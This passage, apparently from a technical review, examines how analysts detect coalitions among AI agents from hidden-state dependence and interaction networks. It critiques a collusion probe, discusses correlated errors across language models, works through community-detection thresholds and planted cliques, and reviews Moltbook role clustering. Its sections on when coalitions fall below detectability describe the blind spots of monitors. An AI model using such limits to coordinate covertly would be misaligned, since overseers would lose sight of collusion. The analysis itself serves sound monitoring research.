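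| | Shared input during measurement | Independent input during measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with joint rewards | Groups appear | Not reported, but there can be none |
| Trained separately | Groups appear | No groups, R = 1.01 |

Whether groups appear depends on the input, not on the training. The two cases with shared input differ in which agents shared it. All twelve control agents received the same input, so their groups reflect the different functions they had learned, whereas in the main game only members of the same group shared a target.

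The comparison with behavior has a similar problem, because the agents received a shared input when their actions were measured and independent inputs when their hidden states were measured. Clustering the control agents by their actions recovered the three groups perfectly, with an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1.00, compared with 0.22 for hidden states. Berg and colleagues call the behavioral result a false alarm that their method avoids, but with independent inputs, the agents' actions would have had no mutual information either. Also, if the method divided the agents into only two groups, its ARI against three equal groups could not have exceeded 0.52.

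The missing control is to train each agent alone to respond to its targets, with no reward that depends on other agents, and then measure its hidden states on the inputs from the main game. If the same groups appeared just as clearly, shared input would be enough to explain them. Running untrained networks on those inputs would also test this, with even less compute.

A shuffle could distinguish the two explanations without new training. The analyst would exchange an agent's hidden states between episodes in which that agent received the same two targets. This preserves the effect of shared input but breaks any other link between agents. In this game, the shuffle would change nothing, because the same targets always produce the same hidden state. Shared input therefore accounts for all the dependence, much as forum choices accounted for all the modularity in the earlier example of 50 separate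 cliques.

Berg and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information can reflect common input or shared labels, and they say that controls are essential and that other settings will need similar ones. They recommend the method for screening, followed by closer inspection, and not for detecting collusion or intent. They define a coalition as a set of agents whose hidden states depend more on one another than on those of the other agents, and the groups in the main game meet that definition. But these experiments do not support their further claim that the method detects genuine coupling rather than similarity.

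Finding agents that share an input can be useful in itself. A regulator would want to know if four of twelve supposedly independent trading agents were receiving the same secret instruction. But someone who can read an agent's hidden states can usually read its inputs too, and comparing the inputs directly would be simpler. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) found a related problem in classifiers that look for collusion in hidden states. The classifiers mostly detected that an agent had been told to collude, not that it had decided to.

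### Four names in one language model

The second set of experiments used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Berg and colleagues gave it short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave and recorded the hidden state at each name, halfway through the model's layers. They treated the four names as the nodes of a network and estimated mutual information from 200 variations of each type of text. They repeated this five times with new texts.

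| What the text described | Split matched the two pairs | R |
|---|---|---|
| Two labeled teams | 5 of 5 | 1.086 |
| One team of four | 1 of 5 | 1.004 |
| Two pairs, described only by their interactions | 5 of 5 | 1.075 |
| All four interacting equally | 0 of 5 | 1.009 |

An R of 1.086 is small, but the pattern is almost certainly not noise, because the correct split came up all five times. If the three ways of dividing four names into two pairs were equally likely, the chance of that would be 1 in 243.

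The paper also reports a team-separation score, the difference between the two teams' average Fiedler entries. It was 0.94 for labeled teams, out of a maximum of 1. The score depends only on the Fiedler vector, so it can be near 1 even when R is only 1.086. It is exactly 1 for both of the four-agent matrices above, although one has clear groups and the other is nearly uniform. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that their strong test statistics reflect consistency between runs, not a large difference in mutual information.

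The four names are positions in one text, not separate agents. One model processes the text in a single pass and can use earlier names when it processes later ones. Berg and colleagues also make this distinction, and they present the experiment as a bridge to language models, not as evidence of coalitions within one.

Word order could also explain the split. The researchers randomized who played which role and which team came first, but their examples mention teammates next to each other, as in a sentence that assigns Alice and Bob to one team. Testing texts that separate teammates' names would show whether the split follows the described teams or the distance between names.

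In another test, the text labeled Alice and Bob as a team but described Alice working closely with Carol. The split followed the labels in all five runs. Without labels, it followed the interactions, and R rose to 1.19. The labels' influence is discouraging for anyone monitoring agents, because a hidden coalition is unlikely to match the official team names. The total mutual information hardly changed between these conditions, so only the split revealed which names belonged together.

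### Noise in the estimates

Even when two variables are independent, their estimated mutual information is usually positive. Sorting two units' values into 8 bins each gives 64 possible combinations, and 150 episodes provide only about two observations per combination. Some combinations will occur more often than others by chance, which looks like dependence. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the approximate bias for r and s bins and n samples:

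bias ≈ (r − 1)(s − 1)/2n

With 8 bins per variable, the bias is 49/300 ≈ 0.16 nats for 150 episodes and 0.12 nats for 200 texts. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The bias is probably smaller in the main game, because the units there output zero for many inputs, which likely leaves some bins empty.

This bias pulls R toward 1 because it adds about the same amount to both averages. Suppose the true mutual information is 0.04 nats within groups and 0 between them. With a bias of 0.16, the estimates are 0.20 and 0.16, and R is only 1.25. Values of R from experiments with different numbers of bins or samples therefore can't be compared. For the texts about one team of four, the average mutual information per pair was 0.19. If that is in nats, almost two-thirds of it could be bias.

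Subtracting the expected bias helps only when there are enough data. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) reports that this correction gave negative values for neural networks, which are impossible for mutual information, when there were too few samples for the number of cells. Shuffling the episodes separately for each agent shows more directly what noise produces. But it also destroys the effect of shared input, the rival explanation for the main game, so it can rule out noise but not that explanation.

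Correlations have a similar problem. If agents are independent, every eigenvalue of their true correlation matrix is 1. In a finite sample, the eigenvalues spread out. For N independent series of length T, when both are large, they fall between

(1 − √(N/T))² and (1 + √(N/T))²

The Marchenko-Pastur range, which describes the eigenvalues expected from noise alone, runs from about 0.51 to 1.65 for 12 agents and 150 episodes. For 100 agents and the same number of episodes, it runs from about 0.03 to 3.30. Monitoring more agents without collecting more data on each therefore makes noise look more like structure. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) warns that an unreliable correlation matrix produces an unreliable network.

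MacMahon and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Community detection for correlation matrices*, applied this range to the daily returns of 445 stocks over 2,500 days. Noise alone would produce eigenvalues up to about 2, and when they shuffled each stock's returns over time, the eigenvalues matched that prediction. In the original data, the largest eigenvalue was about 175. It represents the market as a whole, which moves most stocks together. A few other eigenvalues exceeded the noise range and reflected groups of stocks.

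AI agents may all change together if some of the tasks they work on are harder than others. MacMahon and Garlaschelli remove both noise and this kind of common component before they look for groups. They caution that the largest eigenvalue does not always represent a common influence. If a coalition included most of the agents, for example, removing the component with the largest eigenvalue could remove the coalition too.

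They also show why ordinary modularity gives biased results on correlations. Its null model was designed for networks with fixed degrees, whereas independent series should have an expected correlation of zero. Suppose 14 agents form groups of 10, 2 and 2, with perfect correlation inside each group and none between groups. Under the ordinary null model, the expected correlation is 10²/(10² + 2² + 2²) = 0.93 between two members of the large group and 0.04 between two members of a small one. Both pairs have an actual correlation of 1, but it exceeds the expected value by only 0.07 in the large group, compared with 0.96 in a small one.

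The choice of null model can determine whether an analyst finds any groups. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) found significant communities with one null model even in matrices generated from another null model. It found no significant communities in any of five real datasets when it used a different one.

### Similar agents that never met

Training can also make agents alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models.

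One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, even though they answered separately and could not have coordinated. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. An algorithm that grouped models by behavior would almost certainly put them in the same group. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) similarly used correlated errors to arrange 37 models into a tree of clusters.

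The problem may grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The problem also affects groups of models that check one another's work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine models provided only as much information as about 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, far more often than if their errors had been independent.

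Errors read from hidden states are also correlated between models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on whether they accepted false claims, and compared their written answers with those of simple classifiers that read their hidden states. The classifiers were more accurate, but their errors were at least as correlated between models, at 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the written answers. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families.

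Hidden states can also form groups because agents have different roles. *What Do Latent Agents Actually Represent?* studied a system of four agents that pass hidden states to one another directly. The hidden states revealed the task and each agent's role almost perfectly. Grouping agents by their hidden states could therefore just recover their assigned roles.

Shared training does not make agents' hidden states depend on each other if their inputs are independent. But deployed agents often read the same news, documents and posts, and models with similar training will respond to them similarly. Giving each agent independent input would remove the dependence, as it did in the control, but it would also remove the information that a real coalition uses to coordinate.

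A better test for agents that communicate is to change only their messages. The analyst could record everything the agents read, then rerun them on the same tasks and documents, replacing the messages between suspected members with messages from another run of the same task. If the dependence between the agents fell sharply, the original messages had contributed to it. Any dependence that remained would come from shared input or training. The analyst could also change one agent's private information and check whether its partners' hidden states and actions change. Agents that merely think alike would not respond to a change that only one of them could see. A response would not prove a coalition, however, since ordinary teammates also influence one another.

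## Planted groups that no algorithm can find

A better method can separate the cliques that modularity merges in the ring, because they are obvious in any drawing of the network. Sometimes, however, real groups affect the links so little that no method can recover them. Researchers study this with planted groups. They assign simulated agents to groups, link them at random with a higher probability within groups than between them, and test whether an algorithm can recover the assignment from the links alone.

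Suppose 10,000 agents form two groups of 5,000 and have 20,000 links, an average of four per agent, with 70% of the links inside groups. An experimenter who knows the groups will count about 14,000 links inside them, compared with the 10,000 expected by chance. That excess is 57 standard deviations, so the groups clearly affect who links to whom, but no algorithm can sort the agents into them noticeably better than coin flips would.

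The true division is hard to find because there are so many possible divisions. By Reichardt and Bornholdt's formula, the best division of a random network this dense into two equal groups puts about 88% of the links inside groups. Many wrong divisions therefore look better than the true one, which puts only 70% of the links inside groups.

### The threshold for two groups

The simulated network is a stochastic block model (SBM) with n agents. Two agents have a link with probability cᵢₙ/n if they belong to the same group and cₒᵤₜ/n if they don't. With two equal groups, an agent has on average cᵢₙ/2 links inside its group and cₒᵤₜ/2 links to the other, so the mean degree is c = (cᵢₙ + cₒᵤₜ)/2. In the example, cᵢₙ is 5.6 and cₒᵤₜ is 2.4.

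Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Phase transition in the detection of modules in sparse networks*, used methods from the physics of disordered materials to predict a sharp detectability threshold. Recovery is possible only if

(cᵢₙ − cₒᵤₜ)² > 2(cᵢₙ + cₒᵤₜ)

In the example, the left side is 10.24 and the right side is 16.

Mossel, Neeman and Sly (2012) proved the negative half of the prediction in *Reconstruction and Estimation in the Planted Partition Model*. At or below the threshold, no one can tell from the links whether two given agents belong to the same group, because the probability that they do, given the links, approaches 1/2 as the network grows. Mossel, Neeman and Sly (2013), in *A Proof Of The Block Model Threshold Conjecture*, and, independently, Massoulié (2013), in *Community detection thresholds and the weak Ramanujan property*, proved that efficient algorithms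 succeed above the threshold.

For someone with a real log, the condition is easier to use in terms of s, the share of links that fall inside groups. Since cᵢₙ = 2cs and cₒᵤₜ = 2c(1 − s), it becomes (2s − 1)² > 1/c, or

s > 1/2 + 1/(2√c)

With a mean degree of 4, recovery requires more than 75% of links to lie inside groups, and with a mean degree of 16, more than 62.5%. If 60% of links lie inside groups, recovery requires a mean degree above 25, and if 55% do, above 100.

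As Massoulié points out, the threshold also determines how many links an analyst can lose before the data contain no information about the groups. If agents have 16 links each and 70% of them lie inside groups, recovery requires a mean degree above 6.25. A log that captures a random 39% of the links is therefore at the limit, and one that captures only a quarter can't be used to recover the groups.

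"Recovery" here means beating chance by some fixed margin, which may be small. Accuracy improves as the signal rises above the threshold. *Community detection and stochastic block models* (Abbe, 2017) gives the example of 1,222 political blogs from the 2004 US election, linked by their references to one another. The signal was 7.8 on a scale where the threshold is 1, and the best algorithms matched the blogs' recorded political leanings about 95% of the time.

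### Why the signal fades

In a large sparse network with random links, the surroundings of almost every agent form a tree, since following links outward rarely leads back to the same agent within a few steps. Would knowing the groups of all the agents exactly r steps from agent A help in guessing A's group?

With probability λ = 2s − 1, a neighbor copies A's group, and otherwise its group is random. After r steps the correlation with A's group shrinks to λʳ, but there are about cʳ agents at that distance. Counting how many of them belong to each group gives an expected difference of cʳλʳ, while random variation is at least the square root of cʳ. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore at most (λ√c)ʳ.

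In the example, λ is 0.4 and the ratio is at most 0.8 at one step, 0.33 at five and 0.01 at twenty. If 80% of links lay inside groups, λ would be 0.6. Each step would then multiply the signal by 2.4 and the random variation from independent agents by only 2, so distant agents would still provide usable evidence. The boundary between the two cases is the same threshold, cλ² = 1. A real analyst starts without knowing any agent's group, so if distant agents are uninformative even when their groups are known, the links alone cannot help.

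Below the threshold, an analyst can't even tell reliably whether the groups exist. Mossel and colleagues showed this partly by counting loops. A large random network with mean degree c has on average cᵏ/(2k) loops of k links, however many agents it has, and two planted groups add (cλ)ᵏ/(2k) more. With a mean degree of 4, a network without groups has about 52,400 loops of ten links, with a standard deviation of 229. Groups with 80% of links inside add 317 loops, which is more than one standard deviation, but groups with 70% inside add only 5 or 6. With longer loops, the difference becomes clearer in the first case and fainter in the second.

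They also proved that no other test can reliably distinguish a network below the threshold from a uniform random one. So comparing the network with random copies, which is the remedy for spurious groups on Moltbook, can't rule out groups this weak.

### Ten groups

Decelle, Krzakala and colleagues (2011), in *Asymptotic analysis of the stochastic block model for modular networks*, extended the prediction to q equal groups. The mean degree is now c = [cᵢₙ + (q − 1)cₒᵤₜ]/q, and known efficient methods succeed if

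|cᵢₙ − cₒᵤₜ| > q√c

For groups that prefer internal links, this means

s > 1/q + (1 − 1/q)/√c

With ten groups and a mean degree of 4, chance alone would put 10% of links inside groups, and the formula requires more than 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 55%. At that threshold, cᵢₙ is 22 and cₒᵤₜ is 2, which differ by 10 × √4 = 20. With a mean degree of 16, the requirement falls to 32.5%.

| Mean degree | Two groups | Four groups | Ten groups |
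|---|---|---|---|
| Share inside groups by chance | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 85% | 78% | 74% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% | 55% |
| 16 | 62.5% | 44% | 32.5% |
| 64 | 56% | 34% | 21% |

The entry for four groups and 16 links corresponds to 7 internal links per node. Reichardt and Bornholdt found that at this setting the correct partition had lower modularity than chance can produce. Chance alone would give each node 4 internal links. Researchers had often assumed that an algorithm should succeed in this benchmark whenever nodes had more than 4, and had blamed failures on the algorithm. Decelle and colleagues showed that for large networks no efficient algorithm should be expected to work below 7. Their theory describes infinitely large networks, but their simulations with only 128 nodes came reasonably close to it.

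When activity is uneven, *Spectral redemption* (2013) replaces the mean degree with the average number of further links found after following a random link, which equals the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree, minus 1. In the earlier example where 90% of agents had 8 partners and 10% had 113, this figure is 71 instead of 18.5, and the requirement for two groups falls from 62% to 56%. This assumes that hubs favor their own group as strongly as everyone else does, so a popular author on Moltbook who draws replies from all over the site would not lower the requirement.

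### Impossible or only hard

The condition cλ² = 1 is called the Kesten-Stigum bound, after two mathematicians who studied a related problem about branching populations in the 1960s. Recovery below the bound is impossible with two equal groups, but with many groups it may be possible and still take far too long.

*Stochastic block models with many communities and the Kesten–Stigum bound* (Chin, Mossel and colleagues, 2025) summarizes what mathematicians have proved for a fixed number of equal groups. Above the bound, some algorithm always succeeds in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. Below the bound, recovery is impossible with up to four groups, at least when the mean degree is large. With five or more groups, recovery is sometimes possible, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

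Banks, Moore and colleagues (2016) showed in *Information-theoretic thresholds for community detection in sparse networks* that a simple method can work below the Kesten-Stigum bound. It tries partitions one by one until it finds one with the expected numbers of links inside and between groups. Suppose there are 100 groups and λ is 0.1, so that 10.9% of links lie inside groups instead of the 1% expected by chance. By the paper's formulas, recovery is impossible below a mean degree of about 9 and possible above about 55, while the Kesten-Stigum bound is 100. But 1,000 agents can be assigned to 100 groups in 10²⁰⁰⁰ ways, so a monitor could never finish the search.

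The gap hardly matters when there are only a few groups. For groups that prefer internal links, Decelle and colleagues expected the region where detection is possible but hard to be so narrow that it would seldom occur in practice.

The best evidence that no fast method exists below the bound concerns low-degree polynomials. These formulas are weighted counts of small patterns of links, such as paths and triangles, and they can imitate many of the best-known algorithms. Chin and colleagues proved that they fail below the Kesten-Stigum bound even when the number of groups grows with the network, as long as it stays well below √n. Above √n, they found an efficient algorithm that works below the usual bound. For 10,000 agents, this threshold is around 100 groups of 100 agents each, so the formula for s could wrongly imply that groups can't be found efficiently in a population made up entirely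 of small teams. *Phase Transition for Stochastic Block Model with more than √n Communities (II)* (2025) reports that this and related work have located the computational barrier for √n groups or more.

A 2026 result weakened part of this evidence. Roughly, the low-degree conjecture was that if low-degree polynomials can't distinguish a certain kind of structured network from a random one, no polynomial-time algorithm can once some noise is added. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, refuted it with help from OpenAI's models. The counterexample is an artificial family of networks based on error-correcting codes. Any small set of its links looks random, but a quick algebraic test distinguishes the whole network from a random one, even with a small share of the links randomized.

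Mao's networks are very different from block models, and the theorems about what polynomials can do still hold. But concluding that every fast algorithm fails because these polynomials fail now needs further justification. The Kesten-Stigum conjecture, that no efficient algorithm beats the bound for a fixed number of groups, appears unrefuted as of early December 2026.

*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026), another AI result, refutes an assumption about networks whose links join three or more nodes at once. None of the thresholds here depend on that assumption, but a new algorithm could overturn any claim that recovery is hard but not impossible. The impossibility result for two equal groups is a theorem, so better AI would not change it.

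### How hubs hide groups that are recoverable

Common methods can also fail well above the threshold. *Spectral redemption* gives the example of a network of 4,000 nodes in two groups, with cᵢₙ = 5 and cₒᵤₜ = 1. Its mean degree is 3, and 83% of its links lie inside groups, more than the required 79%. Spectral clustering here uses the eigenvectors of the adjacency matrix, which records who links to whom. In theory, the eigenvector that reflects the groups has an eigenvalue of 3.5, just above the 3.46 where the eigenvalues produced by random links should end, but the second eigenvector was unrelated to the groups.

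The main reason is hubs. A hub with k links and its neighbors form a star, which produces an eigenvalue of at least √k, so a hub with 16 links produces an eigenvalue of at least 4. The corresponding eigenvector is concentrated on the hub and its neighbors and contains almost no information about the rest of the network. The biggest hub tends to grow with the network, so adding agents makes the problem worse. On sparse networks, similar problems affect the matrix in Newman's modularity method and the Laplacian, whose Fiedler vector Berg and colleagues used to split networks of hidden states.

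Roughly, an eigenvector shows where long walks along the links accumulate. A hub with k links gives a walk k ways to step to a neighbor and straight back, so walks pile up around it. The non-backtracking matrix rules out these immediate returns. Its rows and columns represent directed links, and the entry for the links u→v and v→w is 1 unless w is u.

In the example, this matrix has a largest eigenvalue of about 3, the mean degree, and a second eigenvalue close to (5 − 1)/2 = 2, which reflects the groups. Random links produce eigenvalues no larger than about √3 = 1.73. For two groups, the second eigenvalue exceeds those from random links exactly when the network is above the threshold. To assign an agent to a group, the analyst adds up the entries of the second eigenvector over the agent's incoming links and uses the sign of the sum.

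*Spectral redemption* also compares the two matrices on a network of 30,000 nodes in three equal groups, with a mean degree of 3. The non-backtracking matrix placed about 81% of nodes correctly, compared with 34% for the adjacency matrix and 33% for guessing. The paper gave strong arguments that the method works down to the threshold, and *Non-backtracking spectrum of random graphs* (2015) later proved it.

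The non-backtracking matrix also avoids the problem that trees cause for modularity. A tree contributes only zeros to the eigenvalues of this matrix, because a walk that can't turn around soon reaches a dead end. But a small clique can produce a large eigenvalue of its own, which makes large communities harder to map but could help someone find a coalition.

Other repairs, known as regularization, change the network before computing eigenvectors. The simplest is to delete the hubs. Mossel and colleagues note that this makes spectral methods work on sparse networks, but only some way above the threshold. It also discards a lot of data and can break the network into pieces, which would be a serious problem on a site as dependent on hubs as Moltbook. Massoulié instead counted the paths of a certain length between each pair of nodes, including only paths that never visit the same node twice,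 and used these counts in place of the links. The counts are much more even than the original links, and the second eigenvector of the matrix of counts recovers the groups down to the threshold.

Belief propagation estimates the probability that each agent belongs to each group. For every link, it keeps two estimates, one in each direction. The estimate from agent A to agent B gives the probabilities for A's group based on all of A's neighbors except B, so that B's influence doesn't come back to B as if it were new evidence. The algorithm starts from random estimates and updates them until they settle.

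Suppose 80% of links lie inside two equal groups and the mean degree is 4, so cᵢₙ is 6.4 and cₒᵤₜ is 1.6. If one of A's neighbors has a 60% chance of being in the first group, it multiplies the odds that A is in that group by

(0.6 × 6.4 + 0.4 × 1.6)/(0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × 6.4) = 1.27

Four such neighbors multiply the odds by 2.62, which gives A a 72% chance of being in the first group. The estimates start out random and partly cancel each other out. Above the threshold, small agreements among them grow with each update, while below it they shrink until every estimate returns to 50%.

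That makes belief propagation more informative than an algorithm that always returns groups. It also explains how recovery can succeed when the true division doesn't have the highest score. A true division with 80% of links inside groups scores worse than the best division of a random network, which has 88%. Belief propagation averages over all the plausible divisions instead of looking for the single best one, and above the threshold that average correlates with the true groups.

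However, belief propagation needs values for cᵢₙ, cₒᵤₜ and the group sizes. It can estimate these by alternating between inferring the groups and updating the values, but it may converge to wrong values, so analysts should try several starting points. A simplified version of belief propagation, based on the non-backtracking matrix, doesn't need these values and was nearly as accurate in tests.

### A small coalition in a large population

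The thresholds so far apply when every agent belongs to one of several large groups. A coalition of ten agents on a large forum is better described as a planted dense subgraph, a small set with unusually many internal links in an otherwise random network.

The best-studied version is the planted clique. Every pair of n agents has a link with probability 1/2, and the experimenter then links every pair among k chosen agents. Chance alone produces cliques of about 2 log₂ n agents, or 40 in a population of a million. Kunisky and Mao (2026) explain in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* that trying every possible set would reveal a planted clique only slightly larger than that. But the known polynomial-time algorithms work only if the clique's size is at least some fixed fraction of √n, and √n is 1,000 in this population.

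Kunisky and Mao reduced the time needed to find cliques that are smaller fractions of √n. Their algorithms can find a clique of 0.33√n agents in about n²·³⁷ time and one of 0.076√n in about n⁴·². For a million agents, these cliques have 332 and 76 members. The second search would take around 10²⁵ steps, so even a polynomial-time algorithm may be too slow to use. The conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find cliques far smaller than √n is still open, and *Using the Planted Clique Conjecture for Cryptography* (2026) relies on a version of it to build an encryption scheme.

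Agents on a forum are much less densely linked. In the Moltbook comment network that Price and colleagues built, about one pair in 900 has a link. A uniform random network with the same density would have about a 0.3% chance of containing any clique of four agents. A clique of ten would therefore be easy to find for anyone who looked for cliques, even if modularity had merged it into a larger community.

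Looser coalitions are harder to distinguish from chance. Ten agents have 45 possible links among them. The table shows the expected number of ten-agent sets with a given number of internal links in a uniform random network the size of Moltbook's.

| Links among ten agents | Expected number of sets by chance |
|---|---|
| 12 | 7 billion |
| 15 | 110 |
| 16 | 0.2 |
| 17 | 0.0004 |

A coalition with 17 internal links, or 3.4 per member, would be an anomaly. One with 15 would be impossible to distinguish by its links from about a hundred equally dense sets that arose by chance. Real forums also have hubs and threads that create dense sets for ordinary reasons, so a coalition there would need more than 17 links to stand out.

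Even when a coalition is dense enough to identify, finding it may take too long. This network contains about 8 × 10³⁴ sets of ten agents. Kunisky and Mao note that researchers have used the planted clique conjecture to show that finding looser planted groups is also hard in some cases. A monitor who already suspects one agent can search much more easily by starting with that agent's neighbors.

### When other evidence moves the threshold

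These results apply to large networks generated by a block model, which assumes that links are independent once the groups are known. Forum links are not independent, because an agent that joins a thread may reply to several others who are already replying to one another. This creates many short loops, which the tree argument assumes are rare, so the threshold for a real forum could be higher or lower than the formula gives.

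The simplest formulas also assume that groups are equally large and active. If one group posts more than another, an analyst can partly separate them by degree alone. Banks and colleagues cite work showing that recovery is sometimes possible below the Kesten-Stigum bound when groups differ in size.

The most important assumption is that the analyst knows only the links. In the earlier example, with a mean degree of 4 and 70% of links inside groups, recovery is impossible from links alone. But if an investigation has established the groups of a random 10% of the agents, about a third of the others will have at least one link to a known agent, and guessing that they belong to that agent's group will be right 70% of the time. Knowing some agents' groups removes the threshold below which no method does better than chance, though accuracy may still be low.

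Message text can have the same effect. If a classifier can guess an agent's group from its posts with 55% accuracy, the analyst does better than chance before looking at the links. Belief propagation can start from those guesses and combine them with evidence from each agent's neighbors, so even a weak clue for every agent can help more than a better algorithm.

Repeated observation can bring a network above the threshold, though the threshold itself remains. If 60% of links lie inside two equal groups, recovering the groups requires a mean degree above 25. If each agent gains four new links a week, an analyst would need seven weeks of logs. This works only if the groups last that long and the agents keep finding new partners. An agent that replies to the same four others every week adds weight to its existing links but forms few new ones.

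### What an unsuccessful search shows

Ting and colleagues analyzed a network of about 380 Moltbook agents with a mean degree of 4.16. By the formula for ten equal groups, up to 54% of the links in such a network could lie inside groups, more than five times the share expected by chance, and no known efficient method could recover the groups from the links. Hubs might lower that figure, but failing to find groups in such a network would still be weak evidence that its agents were unorganized.

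An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence against organized groups when more of the plausible groups are below the threshold. Suppose a monitor puts the chance that a forum contains organized groups at 30% and expects half of such groups to be above the threshold. The algorithm finds those 90% of the time, and it reports groups 5% of the time when there are none or they are too weak to find. An unsuccessful search then lowers the estimate only from 30% to 19%. If all the plausible groups were below the threshold, the estimate would stay at 30%.

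It therefore helps to calculate the threshold before running any algorithm. If the groups that matter would fall below it, trying another method on the same links is a waste of time, and the monitor should collect a longer log or read the messages. If they would be well above it and a suitable method still finds nothing, that is evidence against groups of that size and strength. A report on the search should state what it could and could not have found, for example that the log was enough to detect ten equal groups with at least 60% of their links inside the group, but not weaker groups or a coalition of ten agents.

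## Six roles among 90,704 agents: choosing the number of groups

In tests with planted groups, researchers usually tell the algorithm how many groups to look for. In a real population nobody knows the number, so the analyst has to choose it, and that choice can determine what a study appears to find. In *Molt Dynamics*, Yee and Sharma (2026) followed 90,704 active Moltbook agents from January 28 to February 20 and reported six structural roles, with a quality score of 0.914 out of 1. But one of the six roles covers 93.5% of the agents, and that group alone could account for nearly all of the score.

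Two agents share a role here if they occupy similar positions in the network, even if they have never been in contact, so a role is different from a community. For example, the most popular author in a cryptocurrency forum and the most popular author in a philosophy forum might share a role but belong to different communities.

### Five numbers for each agent

Yee and Sharma drew an arrow from each agent to every agent it had replied to, then described each agent by five numbers:

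- in-degree, the replies it received
- out-degree, the replies it made
- betweenness, how often it lies on the shortest path between two other agents
- clustering coefficient, how densely its neighbors are linked to one another
- PageRank, which is high for agents that receive replies from other highly ranked agents

They put the five numbers on a common scale by subtracting each one's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Then they ran k-means, an algorithm that starts with k provisional centers, assigns each agent to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its agents, and repeats until nothing changes. They tried every k from 3 to 8 and kept 6, which had the best score.

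| Group | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Low-activity periphery | 84,822 | 93.5% |
| Active contributors | 4,482 | 4.9% |
| Specialized connectors | 1,322 | 1.5% |
| High-centrality hubs | 66 | 0.07% |
| Super-connectors | 11 | 0.01% |
| Outlier | 1 | 0.001% |

The groups may differ mainly in how active their members are, even though the group names suggest different kinds of work. Two of the five features count replies, and betweenness and PageRank usually rise with the number of replies, although Yee and Sharma describe all five as independent of activity volume.

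K-means also tends to give extreme agents their own groups, because it minimizes squared distances. After the rescaling, the squared distances from the average add up to 90,704 for each feature. An agent 100 standard deviations above the average on one feature contributes 10,000 of that total, and putting it in its own group removes all 10,000. This probably explains the group with a single member.

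### How one large group inflates the silhouette

The score that Yee and Sharma used is the silhouette. For each agent, let a be its average distance to the other members of its group and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

s = (b − a)/max(a, b)

An agent at an average distance of 2 from its own group and 10 from the nearest other group has a silhouette of 0.8. A negative value means the agent is closer to another group than to its own. The overall score is the average over all agents, and the study uses a common rule of thumb that anything above 0.7 is strong structure.

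The average silhouette is taken over agents, so a large group counts for more than a small one. Suppose 94 of 100 agents have never made a reply, and the other six have made 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. The six are evenly spaced, so there is no natural way to divide them. The 94 are identical, so a = 0 and each has a silhouette of 1 however the six are divided.

| How the six active agents are divided | Average silhouette of the six | Average of all 100 |
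|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.67 | 0.980 |
| 10, 12, 14 and 16, 18, 20 | 0.51 | 0.971 |
| 10, 12 and 14, 16 and 18, 20 | 0.42 | 0.965 |
| 10, 16 and 12, 18 and 14, 20 | −0.39 | 0.917 |

The last division is deliberately absurd, since it pairs agents that are far apart, but its overall score is still slightly higher than the 0.914 for Moltbook.

The same arithmetic applies to the real groups. If the 84,822 peripheral agents had an average silhouette of 0.977, the remaining 5,882 would need to average about zero for the overall average to be 0.914. If the peripheral agents averaged 0.95, the others would need to average about 0.40. Reporting the average for each group would show which case is closer to the truth.

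Yee and Sharma warn that a large, homogeneous group raises the score no matter how well the small groups are separated, and they interpret the result mainly as a division between core and periphery. But they also describe it as strong role specialization, which the score can't establish.

The search started at three groups, so it could not have returned the two-group division into core and periphery that Yee and Sharma think they found. In the example of 100 agents, two groups score highest. The silhouette also can't be calculated for a single group, because b requires another group to compare with. Even a population without any roles would therefore have been split into at least three groups.

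Their stability checks don't settle how many groups there are. When they repeated the clustering on 100 random resamples of the agents, the average adjusted Rand index (ARI) with the original groups was 0.96. But a large group of inactive agents would reappear in almost any resample. A different algorithm, which fits a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, agreed less well with k-means (ARI 0.49).

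Yee and Sharma divided the same agents in two other ways. The first used 42 features, including posting times, vocabulary and the variety of forums, compressed into 10 combinations that kept 37.4% of the variation. It gave three groups with a silhouette score of 0.45, but the score ranged from about 0.15 to 0.46 across resamples. The second used fixed thresholds and gave 82,516 generalists, 7,603 initiators and 585 connectors. The k-means result had 1,322 connectors, so the size of a role depends on the method even when the name is the same.

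### A core or the top of a long tail

The division between core and periphery may be less sharp than the silhouette suggests, because a population with no natural break in activity can also have a high silhouette. Suppose 512 agents have made 1 reply, 256 have made 2, 128 have made 4, and so on, down to a single agent with 512. Splitting these 1,023 agents between 16 and 32 replies puts 97% of them in the lower group and gives a silhouette of 0.94.

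A histogram of the logarithm of activity would show whether activity on Moltbook has a gap or only a long tail. Running k-means on the logarithms would reduce the influence of the few most active agents. If this changed the six groups completely, the groups would depend more on the scale of measurement than on any boundary between kinds of agent.

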